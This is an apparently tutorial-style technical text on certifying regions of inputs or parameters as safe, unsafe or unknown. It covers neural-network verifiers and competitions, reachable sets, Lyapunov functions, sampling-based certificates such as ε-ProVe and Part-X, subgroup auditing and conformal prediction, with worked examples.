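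Over-approximation never produces a false label, because if the overly wide range stays above 0, the true range does too. Verifiers with this property are called sound. However, over-approximation leaves a larger region unknown. If the evaluator had stopped after the first split, it would have certified 75% of the square for the first network and nothing for the second. With further splitting, the two maps are identical at a side of 0.125, but the second takes 33 checks instead of 21. In a network with many layers, the excess width grows from layer to layer, and the verifier may run out of time before splitting can remove it.

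Modern verifiers reduce the problem by keeping each bound as a linear formula in the inputs, so that terms can cancel. With linear bounds, the second network also reaches 75% after one split. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools have converged on combining this technique with systematic splitting and running it on graphics processors.

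### Why exact enumeration is so hard

An exact list of all safe regions would remove the unknown label. To build one, an evaluator can use a verifier to check whether each box contains a violation and whether it contains a safe point. A box with no violations is labeled safe, a box with no safe points is labeled unsafe, and a box with both is split. In their paper on enumerating safe regions, Marzari and colleagues timed an exact count on two networks with two inputs and only 64 hidden neurons each, which took 234 minutes for one and 196 minutes for the other.

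The reason involves a problem called 3-SAT, which is to decide whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, when each condition requires at least one of three true-or-false variables to have a given value. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a method that solved every instance in polynomial time could be used to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check in polynomial time too. Few computer scientists expect such a method to exist.

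Any 3-SAT puzzle can be turned into a ReLU network. Kaulen and colleagues illustrate this with a benchmark built from 100 random puzzles. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Half of the network checks whether the puzzle's conditions hold, and the other half rules out inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. The output can reach a given threshold only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that could quickly answer every question about every network could also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

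Marzari and colleagues extend this argument from finding violations to counting them. In their encoding, each solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violations also counts the solutions. Counting the solutions of 3-SAT is #P-complete (pronounced "sharp P"), which computer scientists believe makes it harder still. The count could be computed from an exact list of the safe regions, so enumerating those regions is #P-hard. Unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can even estimate the safe volume to within a guaranteed constant factor.

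These results concern the worst case, and many real networks are easier, but no general tool is likely to eliminate the unknown label. Evaluators can use a sound verifier and accept that some regions will stay unknown, or they can give up proof for statistical confidence, as in ε-ProVe, the sampling method that Marzari and colleagues used on the collision-avoidance network.

### Regions of unknown probabilities

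Parameter synthesis for Markov models applies the same procedure to a space whose axes are unknown probabilities, such as how often a component fails. It labels regions accepting, rejecting or inconclusive instead of safe, unsafe or unknown.

In the die example, the two coins must produce a "two" with a probability of at least 3/20. If they land heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$, Junges and colleagues give the probability of a "two" as

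$$f(p,q) = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

One of Jansen and colleagues' rectangles has $p$ between 1/10 and 9/10 and $q$ between 3/4 and 5/6. The highest value of $f$ there is 1/9, at $p = 2/3$ and $q = 3/4$, so the whole rectangle is rejecting. They also describe a small square of "almost fair" coins, with both probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55. This square is mixed because $f$ is 1/6 at its centre, which meets the requirement, but 0.148 at $p = 0.45$ and $q = 0.55$, just under the limit.

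For a large model, the formula can become too long to use. In *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models: Faster Than Ever*, Quatmann and colleagues avoid it with parameter lifting, another over-approximation. For example, if a coin lands heads with an unknown probability $x$ between 0.3 and 0.6, the probability that two flips give heads and then tails is $x(1-x)$, which lies between 0.21 and 0.25. Parameter lifting lets each flip have its own value of $x$, so the bounds become $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$ and $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. If the requirement were a probability of at most 0.3, these bounds would leave the region undecided even though it is safe. Cutting the range of $x$ into four equal parts brings every upper bound below 0.29, so all four parts are accepting.

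Researchers often aim for a classified share of about 95%. This number is a compromise, not the result of a theorem, because each further percentage point takes more computation than the one before. In the two-input network above, halving the side length of the squares again would cut the unknown share from 10.9% to 5.1% but raise the number of unresolved squares from 7 to 13. Another halving would leave 2.4% unknown, in 25 squares. Each halving roughly doubles the number of unresolved boxes when there are two axes, and multiplies it by about sixteen when there are five.

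Classifying 95% of the space can still leave out the values that matter most to a designer, because the unknown region lies close to the boundary. A designer who wants the cheapest components that meet a requirement is looking for values there. They could analyse a smaller area around the intended values instead of raising the target for the whole space.

According to Jansen and colleagues, early algorithms could handle only a handful of parameters, while current ones can analyse models with millions of states and thousands of parameters. Those analyses include searches for a single acceptable setting, which do not require a map. A full map is harder to scale, since splitting each of 20 parameter ranges in half produces more than a million boxes.

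### Reachable sets

Proving a machine safe requires checking more than its controller's output for one input, because each output affects later inputs. A car's neural network controller, for example, sets an acceleration, which changes the car's speed and position, and the controller then responds to the new values. Engineers therefore calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the system can get into from a given set of starting states. In practice, they calculate an enclosure, which is a somewhat larger set that contains the reachable set. They bound the network's possible outputs, use the equations of motion to bound the states these could lead to, and repeat this for every time step. If the enclosure contains no dangerous state, the whole starting region is safe for the period studied.

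*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition between tools that do this. One of its 12 problems concerns a cruise control network with five layers of 20 neurons. The car ahead starts to brake, and the network has to keep a safe distance for five seconds. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved that it does in about three seconds of computation. The proof covers starting gaps of 79 to 100 metres, but the controlled car's starting speed ranges only from 30 to 30.2 metres per second, so a car that starts at 25 metres per second is not covered.

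Another problem comes close to being a region report. Networks advise a pilot to climb or descend in order to avoid another aircraft, which starts about 130 feet below. After each of ten one-second steps, the two must be more than 100 feet apart in altitude. The pilot can follow the advice more or less sharply. CORA's results depend on this and on how fast the pilot's aircraft is descending at the start:

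| Starting descent (feet per second) | Pilot picks the middle acceleration | Pilot picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 | Proved safe | Violation found |
| 25.5 | Violation found | Violation found |
| 28.5 | Violation found | Violation found |

A single verdict on this system would be "unsafe", which would hide the fact that slow descents are safe. But the table covers only four separate descent rates, so a descent of 21 feet per second has no label. Where CORA found a violation, other starting altitudes may still be safe. Each column also covers only one rule for how the pilot chooses, whereas the original requirement covers every choice the pilot could make.

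The number of variables in a problem is a poor guide to its difficulty. CORA took 33 seconds to verify a drone with 12 state variables, starting perfectly level and with positions and speeds within 0.4 of zero. It could not verify a spacecraft docking manoeuvre with only four state variables. Simulated runs looked stable, but the enclosure "explodes over time", as Sasaki and colleagues put it, so the result is unknown. The docking problem has a much wider range of starting positions and a larger network.

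CORA also verified a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, but only after the team shrank the starting region to 40% of its width along each of its four axes. The proof covers $0.4^4$, or about 2.6%, of the original volume. The results table lists the problem as verified, with an asterisk, while a region report would list 2.6% as the classified share.

Training can make a network easier to verify. For a robot that has to steer around an obstacle, CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify a conventionally trained controller, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

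### Regions of attraction

Reachable sets usually cover a limited time, such as five seconds. For a drone that should hover or a pole that should stay upright, engineers want to know which starting states eventually lead back to the resting point. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) defines the region of attraction as the set of all such states.

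The usual proof relies on a Lyapunov function $V$, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. If $V$ decreases over time everywhere in the region where it is at most some value $c$, except at the resting point, a system that starts in that region never leaves it and settles at the resting point.

For example, let a single quantity $x$ change at the rate $-x + x^3$. It returns to 0 from any start between −1 and 1, and runs away from any start beyond them. With $V = x^2$, the rate of change of $V$ is

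$$\dot V = 2x(-x + x^3) = -2x^2(1 - x^2)$$

This is negative for every nonzero $x$ between −1 and 1. An engineer who checks it only from −0.8 to 0.8 gets a certificate for that range. The status of all other states remains unknown, whether or not they are in the true region of attraction, because a Lyapunov function can certify that a state is safe but not that it is unsafe.

The same gap appears in practice. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) studies a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height, in a system with three state variables. The paper proves the Lyapunov conditions with dReal, a solver that searches for values that would break them. Very close to the resting point, where $V$ hardly changes, it uses a separate argument based on a linear approximation. $V$ also decreases at states well outside the certified region, which indicates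 that the controller works from more starting states than the proof covers.

Good Lyapunov functions are difficult to find. Hand-derived functions often certify only a small region and are hard to construct for systems with many variables, according to *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025). The paper's method trains a neural network to propose a function, which a solver then checks. The training does not have to be trustworthy, because the solver rejects bad proposals. The check is the bottleneck because, according to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), interval bounds are often too wide to be useful on large domains and solvers do not scale well. That paper's method limits how sharply the network can curve, which gives tighter bounds and leaves fewer boxes to examine.

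### What current tools can handle

The annual competition for neural-network verifiers gives the best overview of what tools attempt. The 2026 round had 3,618 problems on 553 networks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These are some of its benchmarks:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Region in each problem |
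|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The entire bounded state space |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Part of the state space |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | One image, with tiny changes |
| Mid-sized image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | One image, with tiny changes |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | About 150,000 | One image, with changes to between one pixel and all of them |

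Verification tools do not solve every problem. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, settled 2,575 problems in the 2025 main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples.

In the table, the larger networks have much smaller regions. A ReLU neuron loosens the bounds only if its input can change sign within the region. In a small region around a single image, most neurons' inputs may keep the same sign, so the network is almost linear. Over a large region, many inputs change sign, and each neuron where this happens can double the number of cases to consider.

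Certificates around single images are of very little use for mapping where in the input space a model is safe. For the vision transformers, each of the 3,072 input values may change by 1/255 in either direction. The box containing these changes fills at most $(2/255)^{3072}$ of the space, or about $10^{-6468}$, and a billion such boxes would still cover almost none of it. Volume is not a fair measure, because most of that space is random noise that no camera would record, but the certificates don't show how many real photos they cover either. They are useful for checking that a particular decision does not depend on tiny changes to an image.

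The competition's scoring favors giving no answer over guessing. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When a tool is uncertain, answering therefore raises a team's score on average only if the answer has more than a 93.75% chance of being right.

Verifiers make mistakes, and rounding is one cause. A counterexample that violates the property on one computer can satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues counted two wrong or unsupported answers from CORA when counterexamples had to violate the property exactly, and 20 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth. In 2026, the organizers ruled that only an exact violation in a fixed software environment can overturn another tool's proof. A "certified safe" label therefore also depends on the verifier's code and the computer's arithmetic. In the long run, the organizers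 want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would be especially useful for tools like vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, which two developers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

### Why whole foundation models remain out of reach

Foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots and AI agents, often have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a thousand times as many as the largest network in the table. Their transformer architecture adds to the difficulty because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so the bounds widen quickly. To make the competition's vision transformers verifiable at all, their designers limited them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The resulting models classify only about 60% of images correctly on a test with ten categories. Ladner and colleagues list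 transformers of the same size for 2026.

Even with a faster verifier, someone would still have to define the region and the property mathematically. "Requests for medical advice" is not a box of numbers, and no formula defines "harmful advice". A chatbot also produces its answer one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so an answer of a thousand pieces resembles a control problem with a thousand steps. For an agent that browses the web, there are also no equations of motion for the environment.

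One of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP, shows the current limits of verification for language. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies it, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The designers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting points and asked verifiers to prove that the small network classifies the whole box correctly. The proof covers only the small network. It does not apply to a rewording that the language model places outside the box.

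Kaulen and colleagues suggest that verified classifiers of this kind could filter the inputs of larger systems. Developers can also attach a small safety module to a large model and verify only the module, as in the FEARL method.

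## Labelling regions from test samples

When evaluators cannot prove that a region is safe, they can run the system there under randomly chosen conditions and count the failures. This method needs no equations, so it works for any system they can run many times, including a language model, but the resulting certificate is weaker than a proof.

### How many clean tests a region needs

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ when someone draws a condition at random from a region. The chance that $n$ independent tests all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Let $p$ be the tolerated failure rate and $\alpha$ the risk the evaluator accepts of certifying a region that is really at that rate. They need $(1-p)^n \le \alpha$, which gives

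$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05. A tolerated failure rate of 1% then requires 299 tests without a failure, and a rate of 0.1% requires 2,995. Raising the confidence adds far fewer tests than lowering the tolerated rate. At the 1% limit, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number only to 459.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that the evaluator draws them as the certificate describes. The evaluator has to draw them according to the deployment profile inside the region for a claim about real use, or uniformly for a claim about volume. An evaluator who tests a chatbot with 299 rewordings of one question learns about that question but very little about the region.

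A system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of failing this test, because a single failure in 299 runs is enough. At a true rate of 0.5%, it passes only 22% of the time. The evaluator can instead allow one failure in 473 runs or two in 628 with the same confidence, but must choose the plan in advance. Extending the test to 473 runs after seeing one failure in 299 gives the system a second chance to pass, which raises the risk of certifying a region whose true failure rate is at the limit from 5% to about 7.6%.

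### Three labels from two bounds

A more general rule uses two confidence bounds on the failure rate. The upper bound is the rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time, and the lower bound is the rate at which that number or more would occur only 5% of the time. The region is certified safe if the upper bound is below the tolerated rate and certified unsafe if the lower bound is above it. Otherwise it is labelled unknown.

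For a tolerated rate of 1%, this gives:

| Tests in the region | Failures: safe | Failures: unknown | Failures: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1–6 | 7 or more |
| 1,000 | 0–4 | 5–15 | 16 or more |
| 10,000 | 0–83 | 84–117 | 118 or more |

With 300 tests, a region where the system fails 2% of its tests, twice the limit, is still labelled unknown. With 10,000 tests, the unknown band shrinks to observed failure rates between 0.84% and 1.17%. It never disappears, and a region whose true failure rate is exactly 1% will be labelled unknown at least 90% of the time, however many tests the evaluator runs.

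### Judging many regions at once

The risk of error adds up across regions, as it does across the cells of a model card. If 100 regions are all exactly at the limit and each has a 5% risk of a wrong "safe" label, the chance of at least one such label is 99.4%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the total risk by the number of regions. For a total risk of 5% across 100 regions, each region is tested at $\alpha = 0.0005$.

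| Tolerated failure rate | Clean tests for one region | Clean tests per region, 100 regions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 73 |
| 1% | 299 | 757 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,598 |

The number of tests per region grows only about two and a half times because it depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$. But the correction makes it harder for good regions to pass. A region with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing all 299 tests but only a 47% chance of passing all 757.

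### Splitting until the samples agree: ε-ProVe

The calculations so far take the regions as given. ε-ProVe, the sampling method of Marzari and colleagues, finds the regions and labels them in one process. It first adds a node to the neural network so that a single output is at least 0 exactly when the safety property holds. It then works through a list of areas, which at the start contains only the whole space:

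1. Take an area from the list and draw $n$ random inputs from it.
2. Run the network on them and record the lowest and highest outputs.
3. If the lowest output is at least 0, label the area safe. If the highest is below 0, label it unsafe.
4. Otherwise, split the area in two and put both parts back on the list.
5. Stop when the list is empty or the areas on it have reached a minimum size, a box with sides of length $\varepsilon$. Any areas still on the list remain unknown.

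Formal verifiers split regions in the same way, but they overestimate the range of outputs. ε-ProVe estimates the range from random inputs, which rarely hit the true extremes, so its range is too narrow and it can label an area safe even though the area contains violations.

Marzari and colleagues prove a two-part theorem, and its safety part is the failure-free formula again. Their experiments use 3,500 samples per area and tolerate violations in 0.5% of an area's volume. If violations fill more than that, the chance that all 3,500 samples miss them is below $0.995^{3500}$, or about 1 in 42 million. The method can therefore test about 41,000 areas and keep an overall confidence of 99.9%. It draws new samples after every split, so it never judges an area using the samples that suggested its boundary.

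The other part concerns how much of the true safe area the method finds. Suppose the safe area consists of boxes whose sides are all at least $k$ times the minimum length $\varepsilon$. In a space with $d$ axes, ε-ProVe then finds at least

$$\left(\frac{k-2}{k}\right)^d$$

of it. The reason is that the method's boxes lie on a grid with spacing $\varepsilon$, so a true box can lose up to one grid step at each end of each axis. With $k = 10$, the guaranteed share is 64% for two axes, 33% for five and 0.7% for 22.

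This part also has a condition that the published experiments do not meet. Even the smallest area must fill a larger share of the space than the tolerated 0.5%. Without this condition, all the samples from a large area could be violations although a small safe box lies inside it, and the method would label the whole area unsafe. On one network for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, the safe regions fill only 0.04% of the space on average. The evidence that ε-ProVe misses little there comes from comparing its results with other counts:

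| Network | Inputs | Safe regions | Share labelled safe | Share safe by another count | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
| Robot navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 60.6 s |
| Robot navigation 2 | 22 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 s |
| Robot navigation 3 | 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 55.93% | 75.5 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% | 26.9 s |
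| ACAS Xu 3.3 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 s |

The other count is exact for the small network and estimated from a random sample of a million inputs for the rest. Sampling takes less than a second, but it gives only the size of the safe share, not its location. For the two networks found to be entirely safe, a formal verifier confirmed that no violation exists.

How the method splits an area greatly affects its speed. The results above come from splitting where the cut best separates safe samples from violations. When Marzari and colleagues picked the axis at random instead, the method produced more than 22,000 safe regions for ACAS Xu 2.1 and took over four minutes.

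Some regions labelled safe contain violations. Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on all 252 safe regions of another small network and found violations in two of them, filling 0.03% and 0.05% of their volume. These fractions are far below what the certificate allows, but users have only the certificate when an exact count is too slow. On ACAS Xu 2.1, the certificate allows violations within regions labelled safe to fill up to 0.49% of the whole space. Violations fill about 0.75% of the space overall, so going by the certificate alone, up to about two-thirds of them could be in regions labelled safe.

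A block with a small volume can also be wide. In a region with 22 axes, a block that spans 79% of the width along every axis fills only 0.5% of the region's volume. And a small volume of remaining failures does not protect against adversaries who seek them out.

### Fewer tests with a surrogate model: Part-X

Drawing 3,500 samples per area is quick for a small neural network but slow for a detailed flight simulator. *PART-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that typically uses 5,000 simulations for the entire space. It needs fewer tests because it assumes that similar conditions give similar results.

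Part-X needs a score that measures how close each run came to a violation. For an aircraft that must not hit the ground, this can be its lowest altitude during the run. A positive score means the run satisfied the requirement, and a negative one means it violated it. Part-X fits a surrogate model to the scores so far, which is a statistical stand-in for the simulator that takes little compute to run. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts the score at every untested point and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The standard deviation is zero at tested points and grows with distance from them. Each region has its own model, which helps when the system behaves differently in different parts of the space.

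Part-X labels a region "satisfying" if the lowest plausible score in it is above zero, and "violating" if the highest plausible score is below zero. It labels all other regions "remaining" and cuts them in two along a randomly chosen axis. It stops cutting a region when its sides reach a minimum length, which was a thousandth of the full range in the experiments.

Most of the budget goes to the remaining regions. In the simplest experiments, each one gets at least 10 spread-out tests to fit the model, then 10 more, one at a time, at the points where the model predicts the best chance of a new lowest score. Labelled regions share another 100 tests per round, with more going to those where the model predicts more violations. Unlike ε-ProVe, which never revisits a label, Part-X withdraws a label if new results contradict it, and the region becomes "remaining" again.

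Pedrielli and colleagues derive bounds on the volume that Part-X labels wrongly, and they tighten the accepted risk at every split, much like a Bonferroni correction. With few tests, however, the bounds are very loose. For a region with 20 tests and a 5% risk, the basic bound on the error rate is at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/0.05) + 2\ln 20 + 1}{20} \approx 50\%$$

The theory also assumes that the settings controlling the surrogate model's smoothness are known, so in practice the labels are only as reliable as the surrogate. If the system has a narrow failure zone that no test comes near, a smooth surrogate will predict that the zone is safe.

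In tests on three standard mathematical functions, the surrogate's estimate of the violating area was close to the true area. For the Goldstein-Price function, on a square with an area of 4, the surrogate's estimate was 0.304, compared with 0.302 from a large random sample. The map's violating and remaining boxes covered a much larger area, 1.18, so an operator who used only the satisfying boxes would have given up 29% of the square to avoid violations in 8% of it.

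The main experiment uses a simplified model of an F-16's automatic system for avoiding the ground. The axes are the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and the aircraft must stay above the ground for 15 seconds. Pedrielli and colleagues ran Part-X 50 times at each starting altitude and compared it with 50 batches of random tests:

| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs that found a crash | Random batches that found a crash | Violating share estimated by Part-X |
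|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 0.038% |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 0.032% |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 0.026% |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.024% |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

At 2,338.4 feet, none of 250,000 random simulations ended in a crash, although crashes were possible. The failure-free formula therefore gives 95% confidence that crashes fill less than about 0.0012% of the space. Part-X found crashes in four of its 50 runs, but its estimate of 0.026% was more than 20 times that limit, so the method was better at finding rare crashes than at measuring how rare they are. At 2,338.5 feet, neither method found a crash, but Part-X's estimate was slightly above zero, with a confidence interval that included zero. Pedrielli and colleagues call such a result inconclusive and leave the engineer to decide whether to accept the risk or continue testing.

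### Regions that someone found in the data

ε-ProVe and Part-X can request a new test wherever they need one. Many evaluators have only a fixed set of test results and search it for groups where the system does badly. If they then measure the failure rate of a group on the same data that led them to it, the result will be biased.

Suppose a model answers 10% of questions wrongly in every topic, and the test set has 40 topics with 50 questions each. Luck alone gives a 63% chance that at least one topic shows an error rate of 20% or more, and a 75% chance that at least one shows 2% or less. An evaluator who reports the worst topic as a weakness and the best one as safe would be wrong about both.

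Software for such searches is called slice discovery because it looks for a "slice" of the data with many errors. Some methods try combinations of recorded properties, while others look for clusters of similar examples. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares several of them, including Domino and Spotlight, by how well they recover slices known to exist. One of its measures is how many of the ten most typical members of a discovered slice belong to the real one. A method can do well on this measure and still report slices when there are none. *GH-ESD* (2025) warns that a high error rate in a subgroup may come from noisy grouping, and keeps a slice only if errors become more likely the better an example fits the slice's description.

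Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested how much of what such searches find is real. Their procedure, JANUS, starts from a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long. It divides the test results into a discovery half and a held-out half. In the discovery half, it compares each property's effect on the error rate with the effects of shuffled copies, which can only be due to chance. A property that stands out must then show a difference in error rate of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction on the held-out half.

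The tests used Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model from Anthropic. On 160 artificial questions about linked tables, it failed 65% of those that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others, and JANUS confirmed this pattern. On 115 questions from LongBench v2, a public benchmark, the slice-discovery tool SliceLine found groups with error rates of 85% to 93%, compared with 51% overall. JANUS confirmed none of the 41 properties it examined there. In a separate analysis of the same benchmark, the one property that stood out in the discovery half was associated with a 36-point difference in error rate, but the difference was 5 points in the held-out half.

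A property that JANUS does not confirm may still matter. In simulations with test sets of this size, it found a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and it reached a detection rate of about 80% only when the difference was 36 to 47 points. So despite the negative result on LongBench, it is unknown whether the model performs equally well on all the groups.

Two other papers measure this bias. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) found that, for four of the methods it examined for discovering a model's behaviours, an average of 51% to 67% of the discoveries were false. *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) simulated clinical trials in which software searched for subgroups that a treatment harms. The usual 95% lower bounds for the subgroups it found were correct only 14% to 89% of the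 time, depending on the scenario. They were correct least often in small trials where no harm existed.

### Certifying some groups and flagging others

Instead of holding back data, an evaluator can calculate bounds that are valid for every group on a long list at the same time, then pick any of those groups after seeing the results. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) does this for audits of how well a model treats different groups of people. The method needs only the model's predictions on data it was not trained on.

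The method uses the bootstrap. The computer draws a new dataset of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, and recalculates the result for every group. It does this hundreds of times, each time recording the largest scaled deviation from the original results across all groups. The 95th percentile of these largest deviations determines the safety margin for each group. Groups that overlap, such as women and women under 25, tend to deviate together, so the margin can be smaller than with a Bonferroni correction, which ignores overlap.

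The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In one simulation with a target of 10%, the audit issued at least one false certificate in 17% of trials with 400 data points and in 9.5% with 1,600. With more data, the audit also certifies more of the groups that deserve it. In another simulation, it certified 14.5% of them with 100 data points and 71% with 1,600.

Cherian and Candès use a weaker standard for flagging groups where a model performs badly, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a false certificate. They control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. If an audit raises 20 flags at a 10% rate, about two will be false on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by ranking the groups from smallest p-value to largest, where a p-value measures how surprising a result would be if the group were within the limit. With $L$ groups and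 a target rate $q$, it flags the first $r$ groups, where $r$ is the largest rank whose p-value is at most $qr/L$. For 50 groups and a target of 10%, three flags require the third-smallest p-value to be at most 0.006. A Bonferroni correction would require 0.002 for every flag.

They applied both parts to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. The audit flagged groups in which people who did not reoffend received a "high-risk" score at least 5 percentage points more often than average. It flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. The audit also certified, with 90% confidence, that the share of "high-risk" defendants who did reoffend was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones.

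In a region report, both labels have to meet the same standard, so such a flag is weaker than "certified unsafe". It is a good reason to investigate a group, but any single flag may be wrong. If the evaluator uses the audit data to find the groups, Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data, using one part to find the groups and the other to test them.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) builds on their work but certifies a model as fair if the confidence intervals for the differences between groups contain zero. This reverses the burden of proof and makes a model easier to certify when the auditor has less data, because small samples give wide intervals. The three-way rule would label a group with a wide interval "unknown".

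### Training robots to enlarge the safe region

Developers can also use region labels during training. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, train simulated robots by trial and error. From 1,000 sampled runs, they draw a strict boundary around states that look safe and a looser one outside it. They then give the robots extra training on starting points that lead into the area between the two, where safety is uncertain.

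After the extra training, the bounds on the probability of a violation narrowed from 11–41% to 9–18% for Ant, a four-legged robot, and from 21–48% to 10–15% for CartPole, which balances a pole on a moving cart. At a tolerated failure rate of 20%, Ant would move from unknown to safe and CartPole from unsafe to safe. At a tolerated rate of 1%, both would still be certified unsafe. The extra training helped more than continuing the original training, which left Ant's bounds at 20–45%.

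Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, go further by expanding the region. Their method, Curr-ES, starts with a small region of starting states that are safe according to a simplified model of the robot's physics. It trains a neural controller on that region, then tests it on new random starting states. If a test fails, Curr-ES adds the failure to the training examples and starts training and testing again. If every test passes, it extends the region along one axis and repeats the process. When it can't find a controller that passes, it returns to the last controller that passed and tries another axis.

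The final certificate gives 99% confidence that the controller violates a constraint, or performs clearly worse than promised, in at most 1% of scenarios. By the failure-free formula, that requires at least 459 tests without a failure. The certified region grew to 6.14 times its original size for a cart with a pole and to 224 times for a quadrotor drone. Since the cart has four state variables and the drone has twelve, both regions became about 57% longer per axis on average.

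Four conventionally trained controllers did much worse. In the enlarged regions, they violated a constraint in 7% to 20% of scenarios for the cart and 15% to 54% for the drone.

The 99% confidence applies to a single round of testing, and Curr-ES may go through many rounds. If 20 controllers that each fail slightly more than 1% of the time were tested, the chance that at least one passed would be about 18%. To keep the overall risk at 1%, a developer would have to divide it among the rounds, just as it must be divided among regions.

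A large region can also be certified even if a small part of it is unsafe. The drone's original region makes up only 0.45% of the enlarged one, so a controller could fail everywhere in the original region and still stay below the 1% limit. Curcio and colleagues tested the original region separately and found no violations there either.

All these certificates apply to a simulator, so the team also tested the controllers on real machines, with a large fan as a disturbance. A version trained with added noise followed the drone's route most accurately. The controller based on the simplified physics failed when the fan was on. Curcio and colleagues also tested controllers from the first stage of training, which were certified only for the small region. One of the two cart controllers could not stabilize the cart, and neither drone controller completed its route in a more realistic simulator.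 They conclude that the size of the certified region indicates whether a controller is ready for use. But the later controllers had also trained for longer and on harder cases, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the region's size from the effect of training.

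## Conformal prediction: what its guarantee says about a region

Conformal prediction gives each new case a set of possible outcomes, whereas a confidence bound on a region's failure rate does not show which cases in the region will fail. A set's coverage is the probability that it contains the true outcome. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as needing no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data.

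### The split conformal method

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, split conformal prediction:

1. Train a model and set aside $n$ cases that it never sees in training, the calibration cases.
2. Choose a score that is higher the more an outcome disagrees with the model's prediction, and calculate it for the true outcome of each calibration case.
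3. Choose an error rate $\alpha$. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cut-off, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, put every outcome whose score is at most the cut-off into the prediction set.

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because $100 \times 0.9 = 90$. Suppose a model predicts a car's stopping distance, the score is the size of its error, and the 90th smallest error is 1.8 metres. If the model predicts 20 metres for a new stop, the prediction set runs from 18.2 to 21.8 metres. A worse model with a cut-off of 9 metres would produce sets too wide to be much use, but they would contain the true distance just as often.

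The guarantee is

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the set contains the true outcome}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. The proof is short. Add the new case to the 99 old ones and rank all 100 scores. The new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts it at or below the cut-off.

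This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from the same conditions meet this requirement, but calibrating in summer for use in winter violates it.

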